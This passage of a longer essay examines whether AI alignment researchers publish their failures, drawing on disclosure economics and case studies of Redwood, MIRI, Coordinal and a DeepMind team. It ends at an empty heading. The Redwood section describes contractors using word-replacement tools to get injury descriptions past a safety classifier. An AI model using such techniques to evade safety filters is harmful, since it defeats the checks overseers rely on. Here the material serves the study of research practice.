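Readers might not need candor if they could infer from silence alone that a project had failed. Two papers from 1981 explain when that inference is sound.

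Grossman imagines a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller can put any label on the box or none, but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could earn more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number. Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet the buyers again, because such a seller has the greatest incentive to mislead, and the argument still holds.

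Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. Let v be the product's value given everything the salesman knows, and let P be the buyer's estimate of that value after hearing his report. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never accepts a P below v. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so P and v have the same average. Since P is never below v and their averages are equal, P must always equal v, so the buyer always learns the correct value.

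If this held for research, readers would assume the worst about any project without a report, and every team except those with the worst results would publish to avoid that suspicion. Fear of a funder would hardly matter, because readers would learn as much from silence as from an admission.

Milgrom also considers a salesman who has N pieces of data and a buyer who has time for only k of them. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behavior), the salesman always reports the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest one reported. If a laboratory describes three of its 12 tests, a reader can reason the same way about the other nine, but only if the reader knows that there were 12. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which a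 reader of a research paper usually cannot do.

### When readers cannot tell whether there was anything to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether the managers have any information. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, builds on this model. The seller of an asset may have learned something about its value or may know no more than the buyers. Sellers who know nothing more cannot prove it, so buyers cannot tell them from sellers who are withholding bad news.

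With the apple boxes, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and only 75 percent of sellers have counted their apples. Sellers who counted fewer than about 33 say nothing, and buyers value an unlabeled box at about 33 apples. Half of the unlabeled boxes come from sellers who never counted and contain 50 apples on average. The other half come from sellers hiding a low count and contain about 17 on average. The overall average is therefore about 33, as buyers estimated. If 96 percent of sellers have counted, only those who counted fewer than about 17 hide their count. The cutoff reaches zero, as in Grossman's example, only when buyers know that every seller has counted.

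In this model, buyers are still right on average but misjudge individual boxes. Sellers with bad news gain at the expense of sellers who never counted, whose boxes buyers value at 33 apples although they hold 50 on average. In research, teams with no result yet lose out, because readers treat their silence as a possible sign of failure.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has an example that is closer to an experiment. A seller tests a product, and the test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller reports good results and says nothing about bad ones. Buyers can't tell this silence from an inconclusive test, so they think slightly better of a bad product than they should.

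In Dye's 2015 model, a seller who withheld information may have to pay damages to the buyers if an investigator finds out. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less often, because buyers who expect compensation for hidden bad news will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable. Similarly, a funder that could recover its money from grantees who concealed failures might worry less about their silence, though grantees who also risked their reputations would have more reason to report failures.

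These arguments assume that readers draw the right conclusions from silence, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants held private information that they could disclose to others. They disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was unfavorable. Without repeated feedback, many recipients were not skeptical enough about what was withheld, and the participants who withheld information predicted this accurately, on average. Readers of alignment research rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what an unpublished project would have shown.

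### Why research teams are silent

Research teams differ from the apple seller in several ways, most of which make silence harder to interpret. Outsiders may not know that a project exists, whether it has finished, or whether its results were clear enough to report. Writing a paper takes weeks or months, far longer than labeling a box. Even a successful project may go unpublished because another group published the same result first, or because a company that provided a model for testing insisted on confidentiality.

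Sellers also reveal good news because buyers pay more for it. A laboratory that gets most of its money from one funder, and can describe its successes to that funder in private, gains less from publishing them. It might therefore publish fewer of its successes, which would make its silence a weaker sign of failure. This effect may be small, because researchers still want citations, recruits and the respect of their colleagues.

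The funder can interpret silence better than the public because it knows what it paid for. If a grantee says nothing about a monitor it was funded to build, the funder's investigator has good reason to suspect that the work failed. But the investigator's time is limited, as in Milgrom's second model. A renewal application's list of top accomplishments presents the most favorable evidence, and the investigator can learn about the rest only by asking or by comparing the list with the original plan.

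Research claims are also hard to check. Grossman observes that patients can't easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and readers have the same problem with "our monitor substantially improves safety." His solution for such cases is a warranty, which pays the buyer if something observable goes wrong, such as a car breaking down. A laboratory could do something similar by offering a prize to anyone who gets an act of sabotage past its monitor. Readers could judge the laboratory's confidence from the size of the prize, but most research has no test this simple.

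### How much a reader can infer

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after someone observes its effect, makes it possible to put numbers on these inferences. Suppose that 70 percent of projects fail. Of the failed projects, 20 percent lead to a candid account, 60 percent to no publication, and 20 percent to a favorable account. Of the successful projects, 80 percent lead to a favorable account and 20 percent to no publication. For 100 projects, the numbers are:

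| | Candid account of failure | No publication | Favorable account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 14 | 42 | 14 | 70 |
| Succeeded | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| All | 14 | 48 | 38 | 100 |
| Chance that the project failed | 14 / 14 = 100% | 42 / 48 = 87.5% | 14 / 38 = 37% | 70% |

The percentages are invented, but they show that silence can be informative even though successful teams are sometimes silent too. A reader who hears nothing about a finished project should raise their estimate of the chance that it failed from 70 percent to 87.5 percent. A favorable account should lower that estimate, but only to 37 percent.

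If dependence on one funder moves 10 percent of the failed projects from candid accounts to favorable ones, there are 7 candid accounts of failure and 21 favorable accounts of failed projects. The chance that a project with a favorable account failed rises to 21 / (21 + 24) = 47 percent. The number of silent projects stays at 48, so anyone who studied candor by counting unpublished projects would miss the change. Favorable accounts also rise from 38 to 45, which could make the field seem more successful although no additional project has succeeded.

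If the same 10 points move to silence instead, silence means an 89 percent chance of failure (49 of 55 projects), and a favorable account still means a 37 percent chance. A reader who knows how to interpret silence is misled less by a grantee who becomes quieter than by one who describes a failure favorably. Other teams still lose the details a candid account would have given them, such as which method failed and under what conditions.

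All of this assumes the reader has a list of the 48 silent projects. Someone who knows only the 52 published accounts sees 38 favorable ones and may conclude that 73 percent of projects succeed, when the true figure is 30 percent. After the shift from candid to favorable accounts, the apparent success rate is 87 percent.

Unfinished projects weaken the inference from silence to failure, as we would expect from Dye's argument. Suppose another 100 projects are still under way, 70 of them will eventually fail, and none has published anything. A reader who can't tell these from the finished ones sees 148 silent projects, of which 112 have failed or will fail. A silent project now has a 76 percent chance of failure, hardly more than the 70 percent the reader started with. A public list of grants with their end dates would restore much of the lost information, even if grantees wrote nothing more.

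The example also holds the failure rate at 70 percent, but the ability to hide failures may affect which projects people choose. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) describes an agent who chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, which is 3 on average. The agent wants observers to think highly of the outcome and may have evidence of it to show them. Observers can't see which project the agent chose. If they expect the safe one, they interpret silence as 4, so the agent can choose the risky project, show a 6 and hide a 0. If evidence is available half the time, observers' estimate is then 4.5 on average, so the agent prefers the risky project. Observers eventually come to expect this, and the agent ends up with an average of 3 when the safe project would have given 4.

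A research team that can hide its failures may therefore choose a project that could produce an impressive paper over a more useful project with a modest but reliable result. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that a challenger who can reveal an agent's bad outcomes pushes the agent toward less risk. The agent takes too much risk when more likely than the challenger to have evidence, too little when less likely, and the right amount when both are equally likely. In alignment research, the challengers would be people who repeat other teams' experiments and publish what they find. If these challengers depend on the same funder and protect one another's work, as Kochi feared malaria scientists did, teams would have less reason to avoid projects whose failures they can hide.

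## What alignment researchers have published about their own failed work

A few alignment groups have published accounts of their own failures, and these groups varied widely in how much they depended on grants. Redwood Research received almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit, received money from Open Philanthropy and wealthy individuals. Coordinal Research, a startup, asked Coefficient Giving for funding and didn't receive it, and a team at Google DeepMind needed no grant. If fear of losing funding keeps researchers quiet, the groups that depend most on grants should be less likely to report failures, or more likely to wait until their funding is secure.

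### Redwood's correction of its first project

Redwood's first large project tested adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them. The team gave a language model three sentences from a story and had it write a fourth. A second model, the classifier, read the new sentence and rejected it if it seemed to describe someone being injured. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes a future AI system might cause. The team wanted a classifier so reliable that nobody at Redwood could find an injury it missed.

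In May 2022 Redwood reported that the classifier let an injury through in about 0.003 percent of ordinary cases, while 2.5 percent of the original story data contained one. Contractors then attacked the classifier with software that suggested replacement words. They found a failure every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. Redwood put the cost of finding one by labeling random examples at roughly $10,000. After Redwood trained the classifier on several thousand such failures, the contractors needed 26 minutes to find one. Redwood presented the work as progress toward techniques that might make deceptive AI systems substantially less likely.

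Commenters noticed that the improvement was modest. Oliver Habryka, the Lightcone director who later complained about Good Ventures' influence, had hoped that attacks would become many orders of magnitude harder, but they had become only twice as hard. A thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, and he guessed that the first was much easier than the rest would be. Another commenter thought the $10,000 comparison unfair, because contractors without the software would also find failures far more often than random sampling does. Redwood later compared contractors with and without the software. It made them about twice as fast at finding the mild failures they usually found, though staff suspected that it helped more with serious ones.

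On September 17, 2022, Daniel Ziegler of Redwood wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the team had fallen well short of its target. Adversarial training had neither lowered the random failure rate nor removed the most blatant failures. In about 40 minutes, a colleague had written a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury. Ziegler said that the tone of the first report had been too positive and expressed regret for the misleading impression. Redwood added a notice to the old post.

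The correction is detailed enough for another team to use. It gives several likely reasons for the failure:

- Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier saw few blatant ones in training.
- The team updated the classifier only once while it was collecting failures with its final tools. Contractors could therefore repeat simple tricks that more frequent training might have defeated.
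- The classifier could miss an injury simply because it didn't understand the scene. Fixing that would have taught the team little about alignment.

dmz also warned readers against concluding too much. Redwood had not shown that adversarial training fails, because its own poor choices could explain the result.

The correction is almost fully candid, although commenters had already raised the main doubts. It appeared about four months after the first report, early enough to affect other teams' plans. The first report had included the figures of 13 and 26 minutes, so it was misleading mainly in its tone. One reader later praised the correction for not forcing the research into a positive light.

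Redwood was about as dependent on one funder as a laboratory can be, so the correction counts against a simple version of the fear argument. But Redwood thanked Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of its main funder, Open Philanthropy, for detailed feedback on the draft. The funder already knew what the post said, so publishing it added little risk with that funder. The report that Redwood corrected was also public, so other researchers could have exposed the overstatement, a pressure that laboratories don't face over projects they never announced.

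### The Omega critique

At the end of March 2023, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of Redwood. The group included two technical AI safety researchers and thought signing the critique would be professionally unwise. Before publishing, it showed Redwood a draft and made corrections in response.

Omega argued that Redwood had produced too little for its money. It blamed a shortage of senior machine-learning researchers for two disruptive changes of direction. Redwood had largely dropped adversarial training in favor of interpretability, and was then moving away from interpretability too, after bringing in 30 to 50 junior people for a short program on it. Several employees had lost their jobs with each change. Omega also criticized how Redwood treated its staff, and Redwood disputed part of that criticism.

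The critique's funding figures add up, but one comparison based on them does not hold:

| Redwood's funding, by Omega's count | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, two grants (2021 and 2022) | $20M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.27M |
| Total received | $21.27M |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 20 / 21.27 = 94% |
| Promised by FTX's philanthropic fund but never paid | $6.6M |
| Spent on Redwood's own research and operations | about $14M |
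| Spent on Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran | about $7M |

Omega wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year, without producing 3.5 times as much. That ratio is based on $21 million over two years, which includes the cost of an office for other organizations. Redwood's own funding was $14 million, or about $7 million a year, which is 2.3 times the Berkeley center's. Omega later told readers to use the $14 million figure, but still thought Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million.

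Omega understood that Redwood had never written up a significant fraction of its research. Some of Omega's reviewers had seen unpublished work and thought it was generally worse than what Redwood had published, which is what readers who take non-publication as a bad sign would expect. Omega also doubted that a lack of time justified leaving work unpublished, since in its experience writing up a project takes only 10 to 20 percent of the effort.

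Omega explained this silence by arguing that publishing helps an organization persuade funders who don't know it personally, and that Redwood didn't need to persuade such funders. Open Philanthropy already knew Redwood's plans. One of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board, many of its staff worked in the same office as Redwood, and some people at the two organizations had close personal ties. A laboratory in this position can leave a failed project unpublished because the only funder it has to convince has already heard about it. Dependence would then reduce public reporting even if the laboratory had no reason to fear the funder's reaction to failure.

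Omega offered two other possible reasons. It believed that Redwood did much of its research to decide what to work on next, and that some of Redwood's leaders worried about adding weak papers to the field. It dismissed the idea that the results were too dangerous to publish. Omega was an outside group, and it based these impressions partly on conversations that readers could not check.

### How Redwood and others replied

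Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, answered in the comments. He agreed that Redwood's output was too low and called growing too quickly its most important error. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, also on Open Philanthropy's staff, had warned him about this several times, and he now thought they had been right. He disputed other points, writing that Redwood had reviewed earlier research and consulted experts before it started on adversarial training. He also considered causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a model, to be Redwood's most significant work, though Omega had not chosen it as Redwood's best.

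Thomas adapted his reply from notes he had made over the previous few months, so he had apparently reached some of these conclusions before Omega published its critique. His main funder had reached the one about growth even earlier. This is good evidence of frankness in private but weak evidence of candor in public, since Omega's critique prompted him to publish the conclusions.

Omega had called the failure of adversarial training wholly unsurprising after almost a decade of failed attempts by hundreds or even thousands of researchers. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that critics can say this about any ambitious project after it fails. He argued that researchers often succeed by trying what others expect not to work, and said people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had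 been too slow to see that its methods weren't working.

Steinhardt also reported that the team had stopped the new round of experiments on simpler tasks that Redwood's correction had announced. It stopped after several months because it made less progress than it wanted, and he thought it should have decided within one or two months. He attributed part of the delay to unfamiliarity with earlier research, including a few weeks spent on a problem that was essentially a known one. This partly supports Omega, even though Steinhardt was defending Redwood.

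Omega's reliance on the correction shows that candor can hurt a laboratory for reasons unrelated to its funder. Omega's main example of bad judgment was the adversarial training project, and it quoted Redwood's admission that the project had fallen short. If Redwood had left its first, cheerful report alone, Omega would have had a harder time proving the failure. A laboratory that saw this might reasonably decide to publish less about its mistakes, even if it trusted its funder completely. Steinhardt's objection also matters here because researchers will hide failures if their colleagues treat every failure as proof of incompetence.

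Another response, *against anonymous hit pieces*, appealed to the right to face one's accuser and argued that anonymous attacks on an organization's research and culture invite abuse. Anonymity makes Omega's claims about private conversations hard to weigh, but it matters less for the funding figures and the published research, which readers could check.

Steinhardt also said in the same discussion that he was disappointed Open Philanthropy had not funded several academics he thought were obvious choices, and that he suspected a bias against academia. His own laboratory had a three-year, $1.1 million grant from the funder. A staff member who then handled much of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking replied that they should have contacted some of these academics sooner and planned to talk to several of them in the following months. So at least one grantee could criticize the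 dominant funder under his own name and get a civil answer. A professor with a university salary risks less by doing this than someone whose whole income is a grant.

Open Philanthropy kept supporting Redwood after the correction and the critique. Its *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023) records a $3 million recommendation in June 2023 for the shared office, which about 20 organizations and some of Open Philanthropy's own staff were using. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, but that doesn't prove that the funder forgave a failure. By then Redwood had moved to a different line of research, on how developers can safely use AI systems they don't trust, and the funder may have thought that this work was good.

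### MIRI's secret research

In November 2018 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would by default not disclose the results of research it had begun in 2017, partly because it worried that its ideas could help others build dangerous AI systems sooner. A year later MIRI said it was disappointed with the concrete results, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had largely failed. Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

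Few organizations admit so bluntly that their central project has failed, but MIRI's admission was not much use to other researchers. They learned that MIRI had looked for a way to build AI systems without the usual training methods of machine learning, and that its senior staff had lost hope. MIRI did not disclose which ideas it had tried or where each one failed, so another team could easily repeat the same mistakes. It had announced its secrecy policy two years before the failure and gave a reason unrelated to embarrassment, but outsiders cannot judge how much of the missing detail was dangerous.

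Omega saw this as a warning for Redwood. It wrote that between about 2015 and 2017, people recommended MIRI to newcomers largely because they trusted its staff, since MIRI had published little that outsiders could assess. Omega had heard of similar advice about Redwood. A speaker at a training camp in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–2023 reportedly told participants that only Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who sat on Redwood's board, had a good research agenda, and that their best goal was to work at Redwood. Newcomers who choose an employer this way cannot take its unpublished failures into account.

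MIRI's funding was fairly secure when it made its admission in December 2020. Open Philanthropy had awarded it $7.7 million over two years that April, so about 16 months of the grant remained. In 2021 MIRI announced gifts from two other donors, about $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency holder and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Together, these gifts were more than twice as large as the Open Philanthropy grant. The timing is consistent with grantees speaking more freely when they don't need a renewal soon, but a simpler explanation is that MIRI was reviewing its year in December, as many nonprofits do.

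### A postmortem after a rejection

Coordinal Research wanted to build a platform that would automate AI safety experiments. A researcher would ask it to repeat a published experiment with some change, and AI agents would write the code, run the experiment and report the results. Its founder wound the project down in spring 2026 and published a frank postmortem.

There was never enough money. In early 2025 the founder and a co-founder applied to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA and the Foresight Institute, but received no grants. An investor then put in $125,000, more than half of which went to computing and contractors. The founder parted ways with two co-founders, one after the other, and spent personal savings. Talks with Coefficient Giving began in December 2025 and led to a proposed one-year budget of $1 million for three engineers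 or researchers, contractors, a part-time operations manager and $250,000 of computing. Coefficient Giving declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience.

Most of the postmortem is about the founder's own mistakes. The founder tried to be research engineer, cloud engineer and manager at once, and rarely showed the product to anyone. A friend who finally tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. The founder had one good result, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. A score of 1 means an AI agent has matched a reference solution. The system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, at a cost of about $30,000. According to the postmortem, this average leaves out outliers, and newer AI models already do as well or better. The founder regretted not having such numbers to show funders six to ten months sooner.

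The founder also criticized the funding system, saying that nonprofits have to convince "effectively one big funder." The founder called the application process hostile to applicants, who could wait through a six-month cycle without any contact while spending $5,000 a month of their own money, and said small grants might do harm by keeping people going without giving them enough to finish. Coordinal had approached at least four possible funders, so the complaint is that no other funder was a realistic source of $1 million. The founder had just been refused and so had a reason to find fault with the process, but blamed the product much more than the funder.

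One of the founder's regrets was refusing to estimate how much the project would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The founder had refused because any number would have been made up, but later thought that making one up would probably have been wiser. Whether or not it would have helped, the founder came away believing that funders reward more confidence than the evidence supports. Applicants who believe this will promise too much at the start of a grant, which makes it harder to admit later that the work fell short.

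The postmortem came out after Coefficient Giving's refusal, when the founder had little left to lose with that funder. This timing fits the fear argument, but founders also often write postmortems when they close an organization, because they have time to reflect and nothing left to promote. The founder was looking for other work and hadn't ruled out reviving Coordinal, so embarrassment still carried some risk. The founder deliberately said little about why the two partnerships had ended, and showed the text to both former partners before publishing it.

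### A negative result from a company team

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each ideally matching an idea that people can recognize. Many interpretability researchers were working on sparse autoencoders at the time.

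The team tested whether these features helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still saw some uses for them, such as exploring a model's behavior without knowing what to look for.

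This report described what the team had tried, which simpler method had beaten it and what the team would do differently, early enough for other groups to change their plans. Google paid the team's salaries, so dropping a method did not put a grant renewal at risk or force anyone to look for new funding. An independent researcher with a one-year grant to study sparse autoencoders would have been in a much worse position if the same experiment had failed.

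But companies can discourage candor in other ways, since employees generally need permission to publish and their managers' support for future projects. This result didn't embarrass Google, because it concerned a research method that many other groups also used. A finding that Google's own safety measures for a commercial product didn't work would be a much better test of how freely its researchers can report failure. So the case shows that researchers without grants sometimes report null results promptly, but not that companies in general are more candid than nonprofits.

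### Critics of the whole field

Some researchers have published accounts of failure across the entire field. In December 2024 John Wentworth, the independent researcher whose grant recommendation the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew in October 2026, published what he called a postmortem of AI alignment. He argued that most of the field had failed to work on the hard parts of the problem. He wrote that researchers drift toward questions where they can make visible progress, because people who take on the hard questions get stuck and often leave. The ones who stay have results to show, which attracts recruits and money to the easier questions. He suggested recruiting people with much stronger technical training, roughly that of a physicist a few years after a doctorate.

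In August 2026 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, instead blamed people's fear of criticizing those with power.

If Wentworth is right, researchers may have few important failures to hide, because they choose projects that are unlikely to fail in an instructive way. A more forgiving funder would then change little unless it also paid for harder problems. If Ngo is right, people discuss important failures and mistakes privately but not in public, and funders could learn a lot by making criticism safer. Omega's claim that Redwood had much unpublished research fits Ngo's account somewhat better, although Omega attributed this more to a lack of incentive to publish than to fear. Wentworth and Ngo could also each be right about different people.

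Neither critique directly shows how openly researchers report their own failed work. Wentworth mostly criticized other people's choices, and the people Ngo describes as afraid to criticize the powerful may still be willing to report their own null results.

### Comparing the cases

| Who published | Main source of money | What they admitted | How soon | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | Open Philanthropy, about 94% | Its classifier missed its target, and its first report was too positive | About four months after the report | $3M for its office in 2023, and later over $70M |
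| MIRI | Open Philanthropy and individual donors | Its main project had largely failed | About three years after the project began | About $20M from two cryptocurrency donors |
| Coordinal | Savings and $125,000 from an investor | It never built a usable product | Soon after Coefficient Giving declined its budget | None, and the project closed |
| Google DeepMind team | Google | Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method | Promptly, as far as outsiders can tell | Google continued to fund the team |

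Redwood's case refutes the strongest version of the fear argument, that no grantee heavily dependent on one funder will publish a serious failure. It also shows that a public admission doesn't always end a funder's support. Coordinal's founder published after the refusal, so that case isn't evidence either way on whether funders punish candor. None of the four groups is known to have lost money for admitting a failure.

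The table is less reassuring than it seems because some cases would not appear in it. It would omit a laboratory that told its funder about a failure, lost its grant and closed quietly, as well as one that stayed silent and kept its grant. Both cases would support the argument that fear of losing funding discourages researchers from reporting failures. The published accounts come from people who decided that publishing was worth the risk, so they probably overrepresent those with understanding funders, other sources of income or nothing left to lose.

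The groups differ in more than their funding. Redwood corrected a paper that was already public, MIRI abandoned a secret program, Coordinal closed a startup and the DeepMind team reported a null result. Redwood and MIRI admitted their failures several years before Coefficient Giving's budget for AI safety reached its current size. If the DeepMind team was the most candid of the four, the reason could be its job security, or that a null result was the least embarrassing failure to report.

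Counting more postmortems wouldn't show whether grantees or company teams are more open about failure without an estimate of how many failures each group could have reported. Suppose grantees have 300 failed projects and publish accounts of 5 percent of them, while company teams have 100 and publish accounts of 10 percent. Readers will see 15 postmortems from grantees and 10 from companies, and may conclude that grantees are more open, although a grantee's failed project is only half as likely to become public.

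## The argument that fear of losing funding keeps researchers quiet

Redwood and MIRI admitted failures and went on attracting money. Their cases cannot tell us how many other grantees kept quiet, or why. The explanation people most often give is fear of losing the next grant, which depends on five premises:

1. A public admission of failure reaches the funder.
2. The admission tells the funder something it didn't know.
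3. What the funder learns lowers the chance of renewal.
4. The grantee cannot replace the money.
5. The grantee expects all this, and so says nothing in public.

Silence depends on what the grantee believes, so a researcher who wrongly thinks that the funder punishes failure will keep as quiet as one who is right. Take the nonprofit from the earlier example, which gets $1.6 million from one funder and has a 75 percent chance of not replacing it. Its director may greatly overestimate what publishing would cost:

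| | Actual | What the director believes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the funder reads the account | 90% | 100% |
| Chance that it contains news to the funder | 30% | 80% |
| Drop in the chance of renewal if it does | 20 points | 40 points |
| Average drop | 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.4 points | 1 × 0.8 × 40 = 32 points |
| Expected loss | $1.6M × 0.054 × 0.75 = $64,800 | $1.6M × 0.32 × 0.75 = $384,000 |

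The numbers are invented. If real directors resemble this one, a funder could make them more open just by showing them how it has treated earlier admissions of failure. But if the funder really is as harsh as the director believes, the director has good reason to keep quiet, and only a change in the funder's decisions would help.

### What the funder already knows

Alignment research is a small field, so a postmortem by a well-known laboratory will almost certainly reach the people who handle its grant. Open Philanthropy's staff have answered criticism on the forums where alignment researchers post. *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* (Levine, 2018) describes internal guidance that encourages program officers to talk to people who tend to be critical. A short note by an independent researcher with a $40,000 grant is much easier to miss.

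But the laboratory with the large grant has probably had several check-ins, so the funder's investigator may already know about the failure. The independent researcher may have had no check-ins. A funder is most likely to notice an admission of failure and be surprised by it when the grantee talks to the funder regularly and has made the work sound better than it was. This grantee has the most to fear, because publishing would expose both the failure and the earlier evasion.

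Fear of the program officer, who will recommend or oppose a renewal, can't explain why researchers stay quiet in public about a failure the officer already knows about. For example, Redwood's funder had read a draft of Redwood's correction. If most grantees are like Redwood in this respect, the argument's second premise is false, and the public doesn't know about the failures for some other reason, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

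How much program officers know is uncertain, though. Buck (2021), a former vice president of the American philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures, drew on his time there to write in *Strategic Philanthropy?* that foundations mostly learn how grantees spend their time and money by asking them. He reported that a few grantees will admit in a hotel bar that they frantically reconstruct their budget reports at the end of the year to tell each funder what it wants to hear. This anecdote is about foundations in general, and Coefficient Giving requires so little paperwork that its grantees have few reports to embellish, but it relies just as heavily on what they choose to tell it. Open Philanthropy has described more active funders as supporters who check in periodically with most grantees, and has acknowledged that grantees know more than it does about their issues and their own capabilities.

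A program officer can also know that a project failed, perhaps from a phone call in which the grantee said the classifier missed its target, without knowing why. Redwood's correction also gave the reasons, such as the team's poor instructions to its contractors. Details like these help other researchers most, but they also reveal the most about a team's competence. A grantee could therefore tell its funder about every failure and still have something to lose by publishing a full account.

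Publication also brings in readers who weren't part of the private conversation, who may include the person who approves the investigator's recommendations, the donor whose money it is, and outside donors who take Coefficient Giving's advice. Omega used Redwood's own correction against it. After a critique like that, a program officer who had privately forgiven a failure might find the next grant harder to defend. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but it would explain how a grantee could be frank with its investigator and still worry that publishing a failure would hurt its funding.

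### What admitting error costs scientists

No AI safety funder has published data on how often it renews grants after a researcher admits a failure. Studies of scientists offer some indirect evidence on whether such an admission lowers the chance of renewal, but they measure what colleagues think of a researcher, and funders may judge grants differently.

In 2015 the psychologists Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg reported a study of 281 published scientists, using scenarios in which a finding failed to replicate (other researchers repeated the study and didn't get the same result). The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would harm a researcher's reputation. They also thought better of a researcher who then admitted having been wrong than of one who didn't. This supports the view that researchers' fear is exaggerated, at least about how colleagues will react.

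In the scenarios, however, everyone already knew about the failure, so the researcher could choose whether to admit it but could not hide it. Redwood faced a similar choice after commenters questioned its first report, and it probably gained respect by correcting the report. A laboratory whose monitoring program failed in an experiment unknown to outsiders can say nothing, and the study did not compare admission with that kind of silence.

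Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek reached similar results in 2016 with larger samples. They surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. People judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to replication evidence than by whether the original result was true. They also preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. Yet the researchers surveyed believed the scientist with exciting results would get more rewards. So a researcher can expect colleagues to admire them for admitting a failure and still doubt it will help them win a grant.

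In 2013 Susan Feng Lu and colleagues used citation records, rather than hypothetical scenarios, to study what happened to scientists' earlier papers after one of their articles was retracted (formally withdrawn by the journal or the authors). Citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year relative to closely matched papers by other scientists. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

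This is the most encouraging result for anyone deciding whether to report their own error, but the two groups of authors probably differ in other ways. People who report their own errors have usually made honest mistakes, while some retractions forced by others involve fraud. Authors with good reputations may also be more willing to come forward. The study therefore does not show how much an author would gain by reporting an error that others would otherwise have discovered. It also concerns errors in published papers, so it applies better to Redwood's correction than to a project that produced no paper.

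Still, the results suggest that the fear argument leaves out the risks of silence. Let *d* be the drop in the chance of renewal after an admission, *c* the drop if the funder discovers that the grantee concealed a failure, and *q* the chance of discovery. Silence then lowers the chance of renewal by *q* × *c* on average, so admitting the failure is better for the grantee's funding whenever *d* is less than *q* × *c*. If an admission lowers the chance by 20 points and discovered concealment lowers it by 60, admission is better when the chance of discovery is above one in three. The chance of discovery is probably above that for a laboratory that has spent two years and ten salaries on a failed project, since former staff talk, and probably far below it for a researcher with one null result in a shared folder. A grantee can also avoid the penalty for concealment by telling only its funder,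 so concern for its funding gives it a reason to be candid in private but little reason to publish.

Null results are the most common kind of failure in research, and the evidence on how researchers judge them is less encouraging. *The Null Result Penalty*, by Felix Chopra and colleagues, reports an experiment in which about 500 academic economists read short descriptions of studies. The experimenters randomly varied whether a study had found a large, statistically significant effect or no clear effect, and kept the sample size and the precision of the estimate the same. Participants thought the null studies were about 14 percentage points less likely to be published. They also rated them as lower in quality, less important, and less precise.

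The penalty for null results was about the same for doctoral students and journal editors, so experience did not remove it. It was larger when participants learned that experts had predicted a large effect. This is worrying for alignment research, where funders often support a project because they hope for a large effect and may be most disappointed when a promising idea fails. Yet unexpected null results are usually the most useful, since they correct what people believed. The penalty was also larger when the description gave p-values, which indicate how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, than when it gave the margin of error. Grantees may therefore be judged more fairly if they report the range of effects an experiment rules out, rather than only that the result was not significant.

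A grant investigator could show the same bias without intending to punish anyone. But the experiment compared null results with positive ones, and a laboratory whose monitor has failed doesn't have a positive result to report. It can report the null result, describe it vaguely, or report nothing. A renewal application that leaves out the main experiment might well do worse than one that includes a null result, particularly if the investigator remembers what the grant was for. The null result penalty therefore gives researchers a strong reason to want positive results, but a weaker reason to hide null ones from an investigator who will notice the omission.

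### What people say they are afraid of

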